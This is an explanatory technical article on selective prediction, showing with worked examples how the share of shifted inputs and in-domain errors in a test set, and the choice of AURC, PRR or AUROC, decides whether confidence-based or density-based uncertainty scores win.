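# How the mix of shifted inputs and in-domain errors in a test set decides which uncertainty signal wins

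## What is compared when two uncertainty signals are tested for abstention?

In selective prediction, a machine-learning system answers some inputs and declines others. It gives each of its answers an uncertainty score and abstains when the score exceeds a threshold, either withholding the answer or passing it to a person. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces the idea to a 1957 rule of C. K. Chow's, under which a classifier gives its most probable label if the probability clears a threshold and otherwise declines, with the threshold set by the penalty for declining. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026), whose system identifies molecules from mass spectra, suggests keeping a rejected answer as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to look at.

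The best source for the uncertainty score is less settled. The score can reflect the probability the model assigns to its own answer, the distance between the input and the training data, or some mixture of the two. To choose between scores, researchers usually take a test set with known answers, rank the system's answers by each score from least to most uncertain, and check how well each ranking separates right answers from wrong ones. The result depends a good deal on the kinds of questions and mistakes in the test set.

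### A question-answering system that may decline

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) used BERT, a model that is small and old by present standards, to pick out the part of a passage that answers a question. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They then tested it on a mix of 4,000 new SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other collections, which draw on sources such as news stories, trivia and web search.

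SQuAD is the training domain, and a question from any other collection is a shifted input, whether or not the model answers it correctly. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, and between 18% and 48% on the other collections. A user would want the model to decline the questions it would get wrong, but it has to do this without access to the right answer or to which collection a question came from.

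### Confidence, density and hybrid scores

A confidence signal uses the probabilities that the model gives its possible outputs. When the model picks from a set of candidate answers, its last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The simplest signal is the highest of these, the top softmax probability, and subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score. Entropy, −Σ p log p, uses the whole distribution instead. If the top probability is 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other answer has the remaining 0.4, and 1.23 when four others have 0.1 each.

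A model that writes its answer makes one such choice for every token, that is, every word or piece of a word, so the score has to pool many probabilities. Their product is the probability of the whole answer. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, note that this plain product is often hard to beat on short answers. It shrinks with length, however, even when the model is equally sure of every word. Perplexity corrects for that by averaging over the L tokens of the answer:

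perplexity = exp( −(1/L) × Σ log p(token) )

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a product of 0.36 and a perplexity of 1.41. If the answer is twice as long and repeats the same three probabilities, the product drops to 0.13 but the perplexity stays at 1.41.

A density signal leaves the output probabilities aside and asks whether the model has seen anything like this before. Inside the network every input becomes a long vector of numbers, its embedding, and inputs that the network treats alike lie close together. The usual yardstick is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centroid. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, write it as

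U(x) = min over classes c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the embedding of the input x, usually from the second-to-last layer. The centroid μ_c is the mean embedding of the training examples of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training embeddings vary little. If two uncorrelated directions have variances of 4 and 1, a point four units from the centroid scores 16/4 = 4 along the first and 16/1 = 16 along the second. The formula gives the square of the distance, which leaves the order unchanged. A text generator has no classes, so researchers fit a single bell-shaped distribution, or a few, to the embeddings of training examples. In both cases the signal requires access to training data, which perplexity does not. Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 training examples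 per dataset to compute the signal.

A hybrid score combines a confidence signal and a density signal into one number. For example, the method of Vazhentsev and colleagues uses the confidence rank alone for inputs close to the training data, and a weighted average of the confidence and density ranks for inputs further away.

A probability and a squared distance can be compared even though they don't share a unit, because a threshold uses only how each score ranks the answers. Kamath and colleagues distinguish this ranking from calibration, which measures whether answers given with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. A badly calibrated score can still rank every right answer ahead of every wrong one.

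### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

The test items fall into four groups, according to whether the question is in-domain or shifted and whether the answer is right. The counts below are calculated from the accuracies that Kamath and colleagues report for a test whose shifted half comes from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

| Group | Items | What abstention calls for | What shift detection calls for |
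|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain correct | 3,238 | answer | no flag |
| In-domain wrong | 762 | withhold | no flag |
| Shifted correct | 1,937 | answer | flag |
| Shifted wrong | 2,063 | withhold | flag |

Density signals are good at detecting shifted inputs, which is a research problem of its own, often called outlier or out-of-distribution detection. That success may not carry over to abstention, because the two tasks call for the same decision on only two of the four groups.

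If a perfect shift detector decided when the system should abstain, the system would withhold all 4,000 trivia answers, including 1,937 correct ones, and give all 4,000 SQuAD answers, 19% of which are wrong. With a perfect error detector, it would give 5,175 answers, 65% of the total, all of them correct. Kamath and colleagues therefore call it too conservative to abstain on everything an outlier detector flags, and when they used an outlier detector to decide when to abstain, it did poorly.

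How much this matters depends on the model's accuracy. On SearchQA, the hardest of the five collections, the same system was right only 18% of the time, so refusing every shifted question would lose about 720 right answers instead of 1,937. The tasks are the same only when the model gets every shifted question wrong and every in-domain question right.

### From an ordering to a number

Each uncertainty signal ranks the n test answers from least to most uncertain, and the system gives only the first k of them. Coverage is the fraction answered, k/n, and risk is the share of wrong answers among those k. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every k. For the same model, the curves for all signals end at the same point, because the risk at full coverage is the model's error rate, but they can differ at lower coverage.

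Someone with a fixed tolerance for error can read off a single point. Averaged over the shifted collections, the system of Kamath and colleagues could answer 48% of the mixed questions at 80% accuracy when it used the top softmax probability, and 75% would have been possible with perfect ordering. To compare scores over the whole curve, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, take the mean risk over all thresholds, the area under the risk-coverage curve:

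AURC = (1/n) × Σ, for k from 1 to n, of (wrong answers among the first k) / k

Lower values are better. Some papers sum the risks instead of averaging them, so their values are comparable only within one dataset. Vazhentsev and colleagues do this, which is why the values in their tables run from about 9 to over 6,000.

An AURC means little until one knows what was achievable. Perfect rejection puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. Even then the AURC is above zero if the model makes any mistakes, because near full coverage the system must give answers that are wrong. Random rejection has, on average, the model's plain error rate at every coverage, so its AURC equals that error rate. The prediction-rejection ratio locates a score between these two marks:

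PRR = (AURC of random rejection − AURC of the score) / (AURC of random rejection − AURC of perfect rejection)

A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. In the question-answering case, the average error rate on the mixture was about 40%, and the AURC was 20.5% for the top softmax probability and 9.6% for perfect rejection. The PRR is therefore roughly 0.64, meaning that the top softmax probability achieves a little under two thirds of the improvement over chance that perfect rejection would.

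Papers on language models mostly write the same ratio in terms of quality. Vashurin and colleagues, for example, plot the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects more. If a right answer has quality 1 and a wrong one 0, average quality is one minus risk, so the ones cancel and the ratio equals the formula above. The quality version also works for partly right outputs. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) applies it to graphs that represent the meaning of a sentence, scoring each predicted graph against a reference graph.

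AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It requires every answer to be labelled right or wrong. When quality is a matter of degree, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues complain that this choice has been quite arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

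### Ten answers in two orders

In this example, each signal ranks ten answers from most to least trusted: six in-domain correct, two in-domain wrong and two shifted wrong. The rankings below are invented, but each has a realistic fault. The confidence signal ranks the shifted mistakes too high. Kamath and colleagues observed this overconfidence: answers with a top probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on shifted questions. The density signal correctly ranks the shifted mistakes last, but it scatters the in-domain mistakes among the right answers because a distance measure can't separate them from other familiar questions.

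| Answers given | Added by confidence | Risk | Added by density | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in-domain correct | 0 | in-domain correct | 0 |
| 2 | in-domain correct | 0 | in-domain wrong | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 3 | in-domain correct | 0 | in-domain correct | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | shifted wrong | 1/4 = 0.250 | in-domain correct | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | in-domain correct | 1/5 = 0.200 | in-domain correct | 1/5 = 0.200 |
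| 6 | in-domain correct | 1/6 = 0.167 | in-domain wrong | 2/6 = 0.333 |
| 7 | shifted wrong | 2/7 = 0.286 | in-domain correct | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| 8 | in-domain correct | 2/8 = 0.250 | in-domain correct | 2/8 = 0.250 |
| 9 | in-domain wrong | 3/9 = 0.333 | shifted wrong | 3/9 = 0.333 |
| 10 | in-domain wrong | 4/10 = 0.400 | shifted wrong | 4/10 = 0.400 |

Each risk column is one signal's risk-coverage curve. The confidence column sums to 1.886 and the density column to 2.886, so dividing by ten gives AURCs of 0.189 and 0.289. The curves differ only at coverages of 20%, 30% and 60%. Half of the difference in AURC comes from 20% coverage, where one of the two answers kept under the density order is wrong.

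Four answers in ten are wrong, so random rejection has an AURC of 0.400. Perfect rejection gives the six right answers first and has risks of 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10 after that, which add up to 1.126, for an AURC of 0.113. Hence:

- PRR of confidence = (0.400 − 0.189) / (0.400 − 0.113) = 0.74
- PRR of density = (0.400 − 0.289) / (0.400 − 0.113) = 0.39

The four wrong answers and six right ones form 24 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which a signal ranks the wrong answer behind the right one. That fraction is 20/24, or 0.83, for confidence and 17/24, or 0.71, for density. Confidence does better on all three measures.

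No two answers share a score in this example, but real scores often tie, especially at the extremes. When they do, the curve should have only one point for each distinct score. Otherwise, as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) explains, the arbitrary order of the tied answers adds noise to the AURC.

One also has to check which PRR a paper means. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), a person supplies the correct output for every rejected item, and the error rate covers all items, rejected ones included. Random rejection then traces a straight line down to zero. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this older ratio is AUROC in another guise. If a is the model's accuracy, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives the area under that kind of curve as

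(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Perfect rejection leaves only the second term, and random rejection gives ½(1 − a). Substituting these into the ratio gives 2 × AUROC − 1. For the ten answers, this ratio is 0.67 for confidence and 0.42 for density, while the AURC formula gives 0.74 and 0.39.

Some papers also score only part of the curve, because nobody would run a system that declines nearly everything. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at a 50% rejection rate. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which compares sixteen scores on five language models, stops at 75% and also reports AUROC.

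The same ten answers show how much shift detection can differ from error detection. Pairing each of the two shifted answers with each of the eight in-domain ones gives 16 pairs. Density ranks the shifted answer as more uncertain in all 16, while confidence does so in only eight, which is no better than chance. Yet confidence is still the better signal for deciding when to abstain on these ten answers.

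An AURC does not show whether the mistakes behind it were in-domain or shifted. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with the same sequence of right and wrong answers have the same AURC, however else their errors differ. Replacing an in-domain mistake with a shifted one at the same rank leaves AURC, PRR and AUROC unchanged. The split between in-domain and shifted mistakes therefore affects the result only through the ranks that each signal gives them.

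## Why does the winner change with the mix?

AUROC is calculated over pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In a test set with two domains, each answer in a pair can come from either domain, which makes four kinds of pair. A signal may do well on some kinds and badly on others, and the share of shifted inputs determines how many pairs of each kind there are.

### Four kinds of pair

To count the pairs of one kind, multiply the number of right answers in one domain by the number of wrong answers in the same domain or the other one. The half-SQuAD, half-TriviaQA test of Kamath and colleagues contains about 14.6 million pairs:

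| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 3,238 × 762 | 17% |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 3,238 × 2,063 | 46% |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 1,937 × 762 | 10% |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 1,937 × 2,063 | 27% |

More than half of the comparisons therefore cross from one collection to the other.

For the general formula, let a_I be the accuracy on in-domain inputs, a_S the accuracy on shifted inputs, and a = (1 − π)a_I + πa_S the overall accuracy. Let A_IS be the AUROC on pairs whose right answer is in-domain and whose wrong answer is shifted, and name the other three in the same way, with the right answer's domain first. Then

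AUROC = w_II × A_II + w_IS × A_IS + w_SI × A_SI + w_SS × A_SS

with the weights

- w_II = (1 − π)² × a_I(1 − a_I) / [a(1 − a)]
- w_IS = π(1 − π) × a_I(1 − a_S) / [a(1 − a)]
- w_SI = π(1 − π) × a_S(1 − a_I) / [a(1 − a)]
- w_SS = π² × a_S(1 − a_S) / [a(1 − a)]

The four weights add up to one. They depend on the model and the test set but not on the uncertainty signal, which enters only through the four pair AUROCs.

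The decomposition comes from research on fairness. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, defined an AUROC for pairs drawn from two different groups of people and proved that the overall AUROC is a weighted average of such terms. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of clinical machine learning, gives the four-term sum for two groups, and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) gives the same sum with pair counts as weights.

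In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) apply it to comparing two uncertainty scores. They assume that only the shares of the groups change. The inputs, answers and scores within each group keep the same distribution, so the pair AUROCs stay fixed while their weights change. This assumption fails if the shifted inputs in deployment become even less like the in-domain ones.

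### An invented example at three mixes

Suppose a model is right on 90% of in-domain inputs and 30% of shifted ones, and the two signals have the following pair AUROCs. All these numbers are invented.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Confidence | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-domain | in-domain | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| in-domain | shifted | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| shifted | in-domain | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| shifted | shifted | 0.65 | 0.55 |

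Within either domain, the density signal is barely better than chance. It gets both its 0.95 and its 0.08 because it gives nearly every shifted input a higher uncertainty than nearly every in-domain one. That ordering is correct when the shifted answer is wrong and the in-domain answer is right, and incorrect when the reverse is true.

Take 1,000 inputs, half of them shifted. The model gives 450 right and 50 wrong answers in-domain, and 150 right and 350 wrong answers on shifted inputs. There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 pairs, of which 450 × 350 = 157,500, or 65.6%, have an in-domain right answer and a shifted wrong one. The density signal's pooled AUROC is

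0.094 × 0.55 + 0.656 × 0.95 + 0.031 × 0.08 + 0.219 × 0.55 = 0.80

and the same sum for confidence comes to 0.74. The other mixes work in the same way:

| | π = 10% | π = 50% | π = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: right in-domain, wrong in-domain | 54.2% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Pairs: right in-domain, wrong shifted | 42.2% | 65.6% | 24.6% |
| Pairs: right shifted, wrong in-domain | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Pairs: right shifted, wrong shifted | 1.6% | 21.9% | 73.8% |
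| Pooled AUROC of confidence | **0.80** | 0.74 | **0.68** |
| Pooled AUROC of density | 0.71 | **0.80** | 0.64 |

With the same model and the same two signals, confidence wins when 10% of the inputs are shifted, density wins at 50%, and confidence wins again at 90%. At 10%, most wrong answers are in-domain errors, which density can't separate from right answers. At 90%, nearly three quarters of the pairs lie entirely within the shifted domain. Almost all inputs are then far from the training data, so distance does little to separate wrong answers from right ones, and confidence leads density 0.65 to 0.55.

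Density gains its advantage by separating shifted inputs from in-domain ones, so the test set must contain plenty of both. In this example, its lead peaks at about 0.06 near an even mix and vanishes towards either extreme. The common rule of thumb that density wins when shifted inputs dominate therefore works here between 10% and 50% shifted inputs, but fails above that range.

### Where the crossover shares lie

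Density's lead over confidence is a weighted average of its leads on the four kinds of pair, with a minus sign where it trails. Only the sign matters for finding the winner, so the common denominator a(1 − a) can go. Collect the rest into three numbers:

- K_I = a_I(1 − a_I) × (lead on pairs within the training domain)
- K_M = a_I(1 − a_S) × (lead when the wrong answer is shifted and the right one in-domain) + a_S(1 − a_I) × (lead when the right answer is shifted and the wrong one in-domain)
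- K_S = a_S(1 − a_S) × (lead on pairs within the shifted domain)

The two signals tie where

(1 − π)² × K_I + π(1 − π) × K_M + π² × K_S = 0

Dividing by (1 − π)² turns this into a quadratic in the odds r = π/(1 − π), so there can be zero, one or two crossover shares. In the example, K_I = 0.09 × (−0.30) = −0.027, K_S = 0.21 × (−0.10) = −0.021, and the mixed term is K_M = 0.63 × 0.20 + 0.03 × (−0.62) = 0.107. The solutions are r = 0.265 and r = 4.85, so density wins when the shifted share is between 21% and 83%.

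Confidence wins in each domain alone but loses at most mixes of the two. Movahhedrad and colleagues give the exact condition that rules this out for two groups. In the notation used here, a signal that wins within both domains keeps its lead at every mix if and only if its rival's K_M is no larger than 2√(K_I × K_S). In the example, density's K_M is 0.107, more than twice the limit of 0.048. They also prove that with three or more groups, a signal can win in every group and every mixture of two groups but still lose when all the groups are present.

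### When the model gets every shifted input wrong

The rule that density wins when shifted inputs dominate does hold without limit in one case. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study image classifiers that meet objects from outside their list of classes. A classifier of pet breeds can't be right about a car, so a_S = 0. With no right answers among the shifted inputs, two of the four kinds of pair disappear. If e = 1 − a_I is the in-domain error rate, the formula reduces to

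AUROC = [(1 − π)e × A_II + π × A_IS] / [(1 − π)e + π]

The weights are now simply the error mix, meaning the fractions of all wrong answers that are in-domain errors and errors on shifted inputs. Let g be confidence's lead on in-domain pairs and h density's lead on pairs with a shifted wrong answer, both positive. The signals tie when (1 − π)e × g = π × h, so the crossover share is

π* = e × g / (e × g + h)

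Density wins at every share of shifted inputs above π*. With the pair AUROCs of the invented example, g is 0.30 and h is 0.20, so a model with a 10% in-domain error rate has its crossover at 0.03/0.23, or 13%. A weaker model with a 30% error rate has its crossover at 31%, because it makes more of the in-domain errors that confidence detects well. In both cases, density wins once shifted inputs cause more than g/(g + h) of the wrong answers, here 60%, because that threshold doesn't depend on e.

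A signal can be good at detecting shifted inputs without having a positive h. Xia and Bouganis compared the top softmax probability with the energy score, which pools the classifier's raw outputs before the softmax, on a ResNet-50 image classifier. The energy score was better at detecting shifted images, but no better at separating shifted images from correctly classified in-domain ones, and much worse at separating in-domain mistakes from in-domain successes. It detected shift better because it gave misclassified in-domain images less uncertainty, which makes it worse for abstention. With h near zero, π* is near 100%, so there is no range of mixes in which the energy score wins. Xia and Bouganis also report that the ranking of methods varies with the proportion of shifted data.

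Question-answering systems are usually right about some shifted inputs, as the BERT model of Kamath and colleagues was. The range in which density wins then has an upper end. The table keeps the invented pair AUROCs and the 90% in-domain accuracy, and varies only the accuracy on shifted inputs:

| Accuracy on shifted inputs | Shifted shares at which density wins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% to 100% |
| 5% | 14% to 97% |
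| 30% | 21% to 83% |
| 50% | 38% to 63% |
| 60% | none |

At 5% accuracy, the upper limit hardly matters in practice. Once the model gets more than about 53% of shifted inputs right, density loses at every mix, even though it detects shifted inputs as well as before. A real change in accuracy would probably change the pair AUROCs too, so the exact figures matter less than the narrowing of the range where density wins.

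### Telling datasets apart without telling right from wrong

How much of a pooled AUROC can a signal get from recognising the domain alone? Imagine a score that gives every shifted input a 1 and every in-domain input a 0. All pairs within a domain are ties, which count as half, so the score is exactly at chance there. It gets every pair right when the wrong answer is the shifted one, and every pair wrong in the opposite case. Putting 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5 into the formula gives

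AUROC = ½ + ½ × π(1 − π)(a_I − a_S) / [a(1 − a)]

In the invented example, a score based only on which domain an input came from reaches 0.70 at a shifted share of 10%, 0.81 at 50% and 0.62 at 90%. The density signal's pooled performance is nearly the same, at 0.71, 0.80 and 0.64. On the SQuAD and TriviaQA mixture, a domain-only score would reach 0.68.

The formula also shows that domain recognition is useless if the model is equally accurate in both domains, because the score then stays at chance (0.5) whatever the mix. If shifted inputs are easier, the score drops below chance.

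The same thing can happen with individual questions instead of domains. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) imagine two questions with ten responses each. For the first question, nine responses are right and all ten have a certainty of one. For the second, only one response is right and all ten have a certainty of zero. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found a real pair of tasks with the same numbers, where a software agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps) solved one programming task in nine attempts out of ten and another in only one.

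Pooling domains can also hide how well a score ranks answers within each one. Suppose two domains are the same size, and half the answers in each are right. Within each domain, a score ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it also ranks all of one domain above all of the other. A pair of one right and one wrong answer can come from the two domains in four equally common ways, and the score orders three of them correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.75. Sudjianto and Liu (2025) argue more generally, in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, that inconsistent rankings between clusters of data can lower the overall AUC even when a model does well inside every cluster.

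The pooled figure is valid for a system that receives half shifted and half in-domain inputs and applies one threshold to all of them, because withholding answers from the harder domain does remove errors. It can be misleading as evidence about another mix, or about a system that serves a single domain. Movahhedrad and colleagues suggest using pooled AUROC when one score ranks items across tasks, and averaging the separate AUROCs when rankings matter only within each task.

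### How much language-model benchmarks depend on it

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how well a predictor can do by recognition alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier used only question embeddings from a sentence embedder much smaller than LLaMA (22.7 million parameters), with no access to LLaMA's probabilities or internal state. On ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. LLaMA's accuracy there differs sharply by subject, so identifying a question's subject helps a lot in predicting whether LLaMA will answer it correctly. When the researchers regrouped the data so that training and test questions came from different subjects, the AUROC fell to 0.58.

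The regrouping also changed the winner among the serious methods. On the original ParaRel split, a small neural network that read LLaMA's internal embeddings scored 0.89, against 0.69 for a confidence signal taken from one-word answers. On the regrouped split, the confidence signal scored higher, at 0.73 against 0.70. The network is a trained probe, not a density signal, but it can also learn where a question came from. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that detectors of this type performed near randomly on a dataset they had not trained on, and it also suggests that cues specific to each dataset may be the reason.

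Pooled results for software agents are an extreme case. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied benchmarks on which the same agent attempts the same task several times. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs compared in the pooled AUROC differed in task or model. On 80,036 runs of one coding agent, a predictor based only on how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Among runs that shared a model and a task, its AUROC was necessarily 0.500, because it gave them all the same score. A predictor that used the first five turns of a run had a pooled AUROC of 0.69 but only 0.54 within a task. On another benchmark, a predictor that used only difficulty and subject labels reached 0.83, while predictors that used information from the run reached 0.73 to 0.75.

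With a fixed token budget, choosing which tasks to attempt solved more tasks than stopping unpromising runs early. Early stopping became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, far above what early monitors achieve.

Confidence signals also benefit from pooling. Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on token probabilities with five reasoning models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every combination of model and score, certainty separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong responses to the same question. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, separation of right from wrong responses was close to chance. A system that gives one answer per question can still use a signal of difficulty, but such a signal helps little in choosing among several answers to the same question.

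Pooling can change a ranking when it helps some signals more than others. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports both pooled AUROC and the average across parts for a four-part benchmark on which accuracy ranges from about 40% to over 80%. For answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a score that measures how widely the embeddings of sampled answers scatter had the best pooled AUROC, 0.637, while a score based on the embeddings of the reasoning steps had 0.612. Averaged over the four parts, the order reversed, at 0.602 and 0.610. These differences are small. A method that asks the model to state its own confidence had a larger drop with the open model MiniCPM, from 0.698 pooled to 0.656 on average. In *Why Don't You Know?*, adding further sources of uncertainty to the test set also changed which of the sixteen scores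 was best.

Movahhedrad and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the winning language-model score depends on the mix. They reanalyzed the scores that Vashurin and colleagues had released for the model Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks: exam questions (MMLU), conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). The scores come from 35 uncertainty methods, which form 595 pairs. Movahhedrad and colleagues used half of the data to choose the mixes and the other half to test them.

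One of the pairs of signals is average token entropy, which is a confidence signal, and Mahalanobis distance. Entropy won by at least 0.087 in each of the four tasks, and by 0.15 when the tasks had equal shares. But it lost by 0.12 on a mix of 52.5% MMLU and 47.5% CoQA. Vashurin and colleagues drew their reference examples separately for each dataset, so neither task is shifted in the sense used here. The reversal must come from pairs with one example from each task.

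The winner also depends on what counts as a right answer. Under the released labels, a CoQA answer is right only if it matches the reference character for character, so 63% of CoQA answers are wrong, compared with 45% on MMLU. A more lenient rule changed the labels of 676 of the 2,000 CoQA answers. If all of those went from wrong to right, as one would expect, the error rate fell to about 29% and CoQA became the easier task. A signal that gives CoQA higher uncertainty than MMLU would then lose its advantage. At the same mix, entropy won by 0.22 under the lenient rule and by 0.31 when the labels came from an automatic measure of agreement in meaning.

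Across the whole collection, 239 pairs had one method ahead in all four tasks on the test half, and 66 of these reversed at some mix. To test whether differences in scale between tasks caused the reversals, the researchers replaced each score with its rank within its task, which gives all tasks the same spread of scores without changing any within-task AUROC. All 66 reversals disappeared. The winner still depended on the mix in 347 of the 595 pairs, mostly because different methods were better on different tasks. A smaller trial with the model Qwen3-1.7B gave a less clear result. Ranking within tasks reduced the one reversal from 0.037 to 0.026, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

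Ranking within domains is good for diagnosing why the winner changes, but it can make the signals worse for deciding when to abstain. In the invented example at an even mix, it would lower the performance of confidence from 0.74 to 0.63 and that of density from 0.80 to 0.53, because the rankings would no longer reflect that shifted inputs are harder. Confidence would then win, as it does within each domain. A combined score would ideally reflect that difference in difficulty and still rank well within each domain.

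Large differences in difficulty don't always change a ranking. Movahhedrad and colleagues also compared four confidence scores for an image classifier on photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Error rates ranged from 25% for the mildest corruption to 93% for the worst. In 15 comparisons, the same score won in all four families of corruption, and each time it kept its lead on fresh images at every mix of the families. All four scores came from the same raw outputs of the same classifier, so they probably ordered the families similarly. A confidence signal and a density signal have less in common, so they can disagree more on pairs that span two domains.

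## Can the choice of metric change the winner?

The crossover shares worked out so far apply to AUROC. AURC and PRR also depend on the mix, but they give far more weight to mistakes near the top of a ranking, so a different signal can win on the same ten answers.

### Error rate and error type

Random rejection has an AURC equal to the error rate, so AURC generally rises when harder inputs join the test set, even if a signal ranks answers as well as before. Perfect rejection has a higher AURC too. For a large test set with error rate e, it is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e). The invented model that is right on 90% of in-domain and 30% of shifted inputs gives these values:

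| Shifted share | AURC of random rejection | AURC of perfect rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.094 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.272 |

An AURC of 0.27 would be perfect at a shifted share of 90% and much worse than chance at 10%.

PRR corrects for this by measuring each score against both marks. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) therefore describes it as resilient to label imbalance and uses it as the main metric. But PRR corrects only for the number of mistakes, so a signal's result still depends on whether the test set contains the kinds of mistakes it ranks well.

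The ten-answer example, which has two in-domain and two shifted mistakes, shows the difference. Suppose an in-domain mistake replaces the shifted one that confidence ranked fourth. Confidence ranks the new mistake last, with the other in-domain ones, while density ranks it fourth, among the right answers. Now suppose instead that a shifted mistake replaces the in-domain one that density ranked sixth in the original ten. Density ranks the new mistake last, and confidence ranks it sixth. These positions are invented, but they are consistent with the faults the two signals already had.

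| Mistakes | Their ranks under confidence | Their ranks under density | AURC (confidence, density) | PRR (confidence, density) | AUROC (confidence, density) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in-domain, 1 shifted | 6, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 4, 7, 10 | **0.129**, 0.360 | **0.94**, 0.14 | **0.96**, 0.54 |
| 2 in-domain, 2 shifted | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 2, 6, 9, 10 | **0.189**, 0.289 | **0.74**, 0.39 | **0.83**, 0.71 |
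| 1 in-domain, 3 shifted | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 8, 9, 10 | **0.218**, 0.258 | **0.63**, 0.50 | 0.75, **0.79** |

In every row, four in ten answers are wrong, so the AURC stays at 0.400 for random rejection and 0.113 for perfect rejection. But confidence's PRR falls from 0.94 to 0.63, while density's rises from 0.14 to 0.50. In the last row, density wins on AUROC, but confidence wins on AURC and PRR.

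Real PRRs also change with the kinds of error in the test. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) averages results over eight language models that turn requests into calls to software functions. On simple requests, one version of semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled outputs differ in meaning, had a PRR of 0.49, against 0.38 for a simpler entropy score. With unanswerable requests mixed in, semantic entropy had 0.47 and the simpler score had 0.53. The standard errors are about 0.10 on the simple requests and 0.05 on the mixed ones, so the reversal is only suggestive. A likelihood score computed from a single output beat both entropy scores in each test.

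AURC and PRR always agree on the winner for one model on one test set, because PRR rescales AURC using the AURCs of random and perfect rejection, which are the same for every signal. They can disagree when researchers average over datasets. Suppose a signal's PRR is 0.10 higher than its rival's on the test with 10% shifted inputs in the first table, and 0.05 lower on the one with 90%, so its average PRR is better. The difference in AURC between random and perfect rejection is 0.146 on the 10% test and 0.368 on the 90% test. The signal's AURC is therefore better than its rival's by 0.015 on the 10% test but worse by 0.018 on the 90% test, which makes its average AURC worse.

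### When the curves cross

The disagreement in the last row of the ten-answer table comes from two risk-coverage curves that cross:

| Coverage | Risk with confidence | Risk with density |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | **0** | 0.500 |
| 30% | **0** | 0.333 |
| 40% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 60% | 0.333 | **0.167** |
| 70% | 0.286 | **0.143** |
| 80% | 0.375 | **0.250** |
| 90% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
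| 100% | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Confidence is the better signal for a system that answers few questions, and density is better for one that answers most. Density wins at three coverages and confidence at only two, but confidence leads by enough at 20% and 30% to have the better AURC. The AURC alone doesn't show that the better signal changes with coverage.

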